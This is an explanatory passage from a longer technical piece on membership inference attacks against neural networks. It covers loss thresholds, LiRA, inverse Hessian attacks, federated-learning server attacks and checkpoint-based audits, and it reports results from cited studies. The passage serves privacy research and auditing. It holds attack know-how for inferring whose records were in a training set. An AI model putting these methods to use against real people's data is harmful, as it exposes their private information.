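With 512 models trained on each side, sampling error would lower an estimate of 6.7 by only a little over 1, if the scores are roughly Gaussian. Most of the remaining drop to 1.6 probably comes from the canary images, whose gradients vary during training and may be shorter than the clipping length, and from scoring each model only by its loss. Hiding the iterates doesn't explain the drop, because a canary with a constant, full-length gradient in a linear model would reach 6.7 under the same conditions. Better images might raise the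 estimate, but no one knows whether any real photograph could come close to 6.7 in a network that starts from random parameters.

A developer who computes every gradient in-house, publishes no checkpoints and starts from random parameters can rule out the strongest of these attacks. In federated learning, however, a dishonest participant can submit a crafted gradient, so the developer has to rely on the full privacy bound.

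## What do membership attacks on ordinarily trained networks show?

Most developers train neural networks without clipping gradients or adding noise, so no theorem limits what the final model leaks. The evidence comes from attacks, each of which gives only a lower bound on the leakage. The attackers are usually weaker than the strict observer of the membership game. They have the finished model, or only its outputs, and some data from the same population, but they don't know the rest of the training set.

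The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues studied, is the loss test that auditors apply to canaries. The attacker guesses that Alice's record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off. Researchers disagree about how much an attacker gains by also looking at the parameters.

### Is the loss all an attacker needs?

Someone who has a network's weights can compute more than the loss on Alice's record, including the gradient of that loss and the output of every hidden neuron. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that this extra information doesn't help an attacker who already has the loss.

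Their argument starts with the randomness in training. Random batches mean that the same data can lead to many different final models. They assume that the probability of ending at parameters θ is proportional to

e^(−(total training loss at θ)/T)

This is a *Boltzmann distribution*, which physicists use to describe systems at a given temperature, with the training loss in place of energy. The constant T controls the randomness. If T is close to 0, training almost always ends at the minimum of the loss. A larger T spreads the final models out.

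The total loss is a sum over records, so adding Alice's record multiplies this expression by e^(−ℓ(θ)/T), where ℓ(θ) is the loss on her record. The probabilities must still add up to 1, which requires dividing by a constant. For an attacker who knows the other records, the evidence that Alice was in the training set is therefore

log(probability of θ with Alice / probability of θ without her) = (τ − ℓ(θ))/T

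Here τ is −T times the logarithm of the average of e^(−ℓ/T) over models trained without Alice's record. No test can do better than one that uses this ratio, which depends on the parameters only through her loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an attacker who doesn't know the other records and has to average over the possibilities.

Suppose T = 0.1, τ = 0.5 and the model's loss on Alice's record is 0.3. The log ratio is 2, so this model is about 7.4 times as likely if her record was in the training set as if it wasn't. An attacker who started with even odds should now be 88% sure that her record was in the set.

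The cut-off τ is roughly the loss a model would have on Alice's record if it had not trained on it. Some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them, so an ideal attacker uses a separate cut-off for each record.

Sablayrolles and colleagues tested a single cut-off for all images and a separate one for each image, which they estimated by training 30 additional models. On a small convolutional network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, the single cut-off was right 77.1% of the time and the separate ones 77.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a ResNet-101 trained on half of ImageNet, the single cut-off was right 90.4% of the time, but only 68.0% when the training images were heavily flipped and cropped at random.

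They also tested a convex model, a logistic regression that separated trucks from boats using features from a pretrained network. Here they used a third attack that needs the parameters. It compares θ with the parameters θ₀ of a model trained on other data, and calculates

−(θ − θ₀)·∇ℓ(θ₀)

The score is high if θ differs from θ₀ in the direction Alice's record would have pushed it. With 400 images, half of them in the training set, this attack was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for an attack that used a single cut-off on the loss. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%.

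When θ is close to θ₀, the score is approximately ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ(θ), the amount by which Alice's loss is lower than in the reference model. The attack is therefore close to a loss attack with an individual cut-off, so its success is weak evidence that parameter access helps. The attack also doesn't work on neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with very different parameters, for example with their hidden neurons in a different order.

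*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) still gives this argument as a reason for studying only attacks that query the model.

### Why accuracy misleads

The percentages above are averages over many records, so they can hide the people most at risk. Suppose two attackers each test 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first labels 100 of the members as members and everyone else as non-members. The second labels 550 members and 450 non-members as members. Both are right about 55% of the people they test, but everyone the first attacker labels as a member was in the training set, while 45% of the people the second labels as members were not.

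The difference grows when members are rare. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, about 99% of the people the second attacker identifies as members are not.

Attacks that use a single cut-off on the loss tend to be of the second kind. Sablayrolles and colleagues noticed that a high loss is good evidence that a record was not in the training set, but a low loss may only mean that the record is easy. Researchers therefore now usually report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

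The standard attack at these low rates is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. The attacker trains reference models, some with Alice's record and some without. For each model, the attacker computes log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label for Alice's record. These values have a roughly Gaussian distribution. The attacker then fits one Gaussian to the values from models trained with her record and another to the values from models trained without it, and compares how likely the attacked model's value is under each. A version that needs less computation uses only the models trained without her record.

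In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) show how much this adjustment matters. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 without any defence and tried to detect mislabelled training images. At a 0.1% false positive rate, an earlier attack that doesn't adjust for each image found 23% of them, and LiRA found 97%. If the curve is Gaussian, LiRA's result corresponds to a μ of about 5. Mislabelled images are easier to detect than ordinary ones because a network can learn a wrong label only by memorising it.

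### What the parameters add

Stochastic gradient descent doesn't generally produce a Boltzmann distribution. A training method called Langevin dynamics does, but it adds carefully scaled Gaussian noise and shrinks the step size towards zero. Ordinary training takes substantial steps, and its randomness comes from the batches.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, worked out the best attack for SGD itself. They make these main assumptions:

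- The loss is quadratic, at least close to the minimum that training approaches.
- Training has reached a *stationary state*, in which the parameters fluctuate around that minimum and the size of the fluctuations no longer changes.
- Removing one record changes neither the curvature of the loss at the minimum nor the value of the loss there.

They also rely on earlier results showing that batch noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. The pull back towards the minimum is strongest there too, and the two effects cancel. With small steps and no weight decay, their formula therefore predicts that the parameters scatter equally in every direction, whereas a Boltzmann distribution would scatter them widely in flat directions and narrowly in steep ones.

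If the scatter is equal in every direction, the best test is whether the final parameters are closer to the minimum with Alice's record or the minimum without it. The attacker can do this with the *Hessian* H, the matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction. Near a quadratic minimum, multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ gives the distance and direction from the minimum to the current parameters.

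Let g be the gradient of Alice's loss at the final parameters, G the average gradient of the other records, and n the number of records. Apart from a constant factor, the main part of the score is

−(1/n)‖H⁻¹g‖² − 2(H⁻¹G)·(H⁻¹g)

This is n times the squared distance to the minimum without Alice, minus n times the squared distance to the minimum with her. The full formula adds a term for her loss and two terms for weight decay.

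A model with two parameters shows why the loss can miss this evidence. Suppose the curvature is 0.01 in one direction and 1 in the other, there are 100 records, and Alice's gradient is (0.1, 1). Her record moves the minimum by 0.1 in the flat direction and 0.01 in the steep one. If SGD scatters the parameters with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction, an attacker who sees the parameters has μ ≈ 2.

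An attacker who sees only Alice's loss learns roughly how far the parameters have moved along her gradient, which points mostly in the steep direction. Her record moves the minimum by only 0.02 along that line, so μ ≈ 0.4. At a 1% false positive rate, this attacker detects her about 2.7% of the time, compared with about 37% for the first attacker. If the scatter followed a Boltzmann distribution, the two would do equally well.

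These assumptions exclude some important cases. Suri and colleagues expect the third to hold if the record is not an outlier, but outliers are often the most exposed people. Their formula also gives no scatter if the network fits its training data perfectly.

They turned the score into the *inverse Hessian attack* and tested it on three small models. They trained 128 copies of each model on random halves of the data, without adding noise. The table shows the percentage of members that each attack detected.

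| Model | Loss cut-off, 1% FPR | LiRA, 1% FPR | Inverse Hessian, 1% FPR | LiRA, 0.1% FPR | Inverse Hessian, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, 32 hidden neurons | 0.97 | 4.70 | 13.69 | 0.98 | 7.52 |
| Clothing images, 6 hidden neurons | 1.00 | 2.98 | 4.06 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Odd or even digits, logistic regression | 0.97 | 2.77 | 2.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The two networks with hidden neurons have non-convex losses, so only the third model's loss could be convex. Suri and colleagues trained that model with squared error, which is convex if the model's output is linear but not if it passes through a sigmoid. They chose the model because it was likely to satisfy the quadratic assumption, yet it is the one on which their attack did worse than LiRA.

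The inverse Hessian attack also has an advantage over LiRA because its attacker knows every other training record. Without that knowledge, it performs much worse. To check whether the knowledge explained the gain, Suri and colleagues gave it to a loss-based attack too. For each target record, they trained 100 reference models on all the other records. On a smaller set of shopping records, the loss-based attack reached an AUROC of 0.737 and the inverse Hessian attack 0.791.

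But LiRA reached 0.767 in the same test with less knowledge of the training set. The loss-based attacks were evidently not making the best use of the information available, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the parameters. Suri and colleagues say it remains unclear how far the best attack with parameters outperforms the best attack without them.

The method is also hard to scale. The Hessian of a network with 20,000 parameters has 400 million entries, and with 10 million parameters it has 100 trillion. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix worked as well on the small models but took 85 seconds per record.

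### What the training history adds

In federated learning, the server receives a series of updates from each participant. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) tested whether this makes membership inference easier. The attacker knew half of the training set and used those records, plus some that were not in it, to train a second neural network to distinguish members from non-members. This network's main input was the gradient of the loss on each record, because training pushes members' gradients towards zero.

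The table shows the accuracy of these attacks. In the last column, four participants trained together, and the server based its attack on observations of one participant's model at five epochs.

| Data and network | Final model, outputs only | Final model, with gradients | Server, five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 74.3% | 79.2% |
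| Hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% | 66.4% |
| Shopping records | 67.6% | 73.4% | 72.4% |

The history helped on CIFAR-100 but not on the other two datasets. The columns come from different training runs, so they don't isolate the effect of seeing more iterates. Each CIFAR-100 participant had 30,000 images, while the stand-alone models had 50,000, and smaller training sets usually increase memorisation. On the hospital and shopping records, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr think averaging the participants' models diluted each one's influence. The benefit of gradients on DenseNet is also uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives 54.5% for the attack on outputs, not 67.7%.

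A participant who sees only the averaged model has less information. With AlexNet, this attacker's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. A dishonest server can do better than an honest one by changing the shared parameters to raise the loss on Alice's record. If a participant has her record, their training quickly brings the loss back down. The server reached 92.1% accuracy when it also cut that participant off from the others' updates. Such a server could also try gradient inversion, which reconstructs records instead of testing for them.

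Releasing updated versions of a model gives attackers more information about its training data. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022), Jagielski, Wu and colleagues attacked the old and new versions separately and combined the scores. This worked significantly better than attacking a single version, and membership was easier to infer when the data changed suddenly than when it changed gradually.

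An attacker with only the final model can imitate a training history. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022), Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a new network to copy the target model's outputs and recorded the copy's loss on the suspected record after each epoch. This series of losses gave a stronger attack than the final loss alone. The copy learns only from the target's outputs, so it can't contain more information about the record than the target does. Attacks that use only the final loss therefore miss some of the information in the target model.

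Rita and colleagues used real checkpoints for a different purpose, an attack that doesn't need reference models. LiRA needs reference models trained without Alice's record, and for large networks these take too much compute to train. The attack instead compares the target model's score on Alice's image with its scores on similar images, such as the closest test images or variations made by an image generator. If Alice's image scores much higher, the attacker guesses that it was in the training data.

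Close neighbours of Alice's image are good comparisons, but a model that has memorised her image may also be unusually confident about them. To avoid this, the attacker scores the neighbours on a checkpoint from early in training, before the network has memorised much, and scores Alice's image on the final model. On CIFAR-100 without defences, this raised the detection rate of the test-image version from 74.9% to 99.0% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

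That is less impressive than it sounds, because the earlier attack without individual adjustments already detected 99.3% of the mislabelled images in that setting. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint attack detected 85%, compared with 23% for the earlier attack. LiRA detected 97% from the final model alone, using reference models. Here the checkpoint saved the attacker computing time, but an attacker with reference models could learn as much from the final model. Rita and colleagues also chose the checkpoint that gave the highest leakage, which an outside attacker couldn't do without already knowing which images were in the training data.

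### When does the leakage build up?

The attack by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr was much more accurate when the server observed later epochs. On AlexNet, its accuracy was 57.4% with five snapshots from epochs 5 to 25 and 85.1% with five from epochs 100 to 300. Nasr et al. suggest that a network learns general features first and unusual examples later.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, followed individual images through 400 epochs of training. They ran LiRA on a checkpoint every 10 epochs and calculated each image's true and false positive rates across many models. They used standard optimisers that add no noise to the gradients.

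On complex datasets such as CIFAR-10, more than 70% of the images that ended up vulnerable were already vulnerable by epoch 150. If vulnerability had appeared at a steady rate, the share would have been about 38%. Images that were hard to learn were the most vulnerable. In the largest network, the correlation between the model's uncertainty about an image and the speed at which the image became vulnerable was as high as 0.92. The length of an image's gradient had almost no correlation with its vulnerability.

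With a convex loss and added noise, the final model mostly reveals information about the data used in the last steps, because later noise masks the effect of earlier steps. Ordinary training adds no such noise and reuses the hard images every epoch, so an image memorised by epoch 150 can remain vulnerable to membership attacks until the end of training.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between a convex and a non-convex model. Its method audits a finished model using examples known to be in the training set and others known not to be, without planting canaries or retraining.

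The two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by vocabulary alone. The auditor therefore uses each example's features to estimate the probability π that it is a member, and keeps a guess about that example with probability min(π, 1 − π) / max(π, 1 − π). A guess is always kept when π = 0.5, but only a ninth of the time when π = 0.9. The auditor then computes a lower bound on μ from the number of correct guesses that remain.

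The CIFAR-10 audit used 50,000 generated images as non-members and covered four versions of a Wide ResNet after 100 epochs. The ranges in the table come from four ways of estimating π.

| What the trainer fitted on CIFAR-10 | Trained parameters | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear last layer on frozen pretrained features | 20,490 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Three-layer head on the same frozen features | 16.8 million | 0.59–0.65 |
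| Whole network, starting from pretrained weights | 66.9 million | 0.43–0.51 |
| Whole network, from scratch | 66.9 million | 0.58–0.62 |

At a 1% false positive rate, a μ of 0.08 allows a detection rate of about 1.2%, and a μ of 0.6 allows about 4.2%. The linear layer's bound was still below 0.09 at the end of training. The bounds for the three-layer head and for the network trained from scratch rose gradually, then levelled off near 0.6.

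This plateau resembles the one that Altschuler and Talwar proved for convex losses, but it has a different cause. Training used ordinary SGD, which adds no noise to hide traces of earlier updates. The step size also shrank towards zero on a fixed schedule and was below 3% of its peak by epoch 90. When a network's weights barely change, its attack scores stay almost the same from one epoch to the next, whatever it has memorised.

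The true leakage could also have kept growing while the score stayed level. The audit used only the loss on each image, and a stronger attack might have found this growth. The audit also pooled guesses about thousands of ordinary images, so a few unusual ones could have become easier to detect without much effect on the bound. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images that Rita and colleagues planted had a μ of about 5, although in different networks. Each point on the curve describes an attacker who sees one checkpoint, and Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues warn against reading the curve as the leakage from releasing several checkpoints.

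Their language model showed no plateau. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text without noise and audited three checkpoints from the same run. The bound on μ was about 0.2 at epoch 37, 0.5 to 0.6 at epoch 75, and 0.7 to 0.8 at epoch 150, while the loss on held-out text rose. Without the correction for the difference between real and generated text, the bound at epoch 150 would have been 1.86, more than twice as high.

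The linear layer's low score is consistent with convex models leaking less, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of convexity from that of size. The three-layer head used the same frozen features and leaked about as much as the network trained from scratch. It was non-convex, but also had 820 times as many parameters as the linear layer. With 2,048 features and 50,000 training images, a linear layer has limited capacity to memorise individual images. A linear layer with more features than images could fit almost any labels, and its loss would still be convex.

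The low score is also weak evidence of protection against the strict observer. Noiseless training offers no protection if that observer also knows the starting parameters and the order of the batches.
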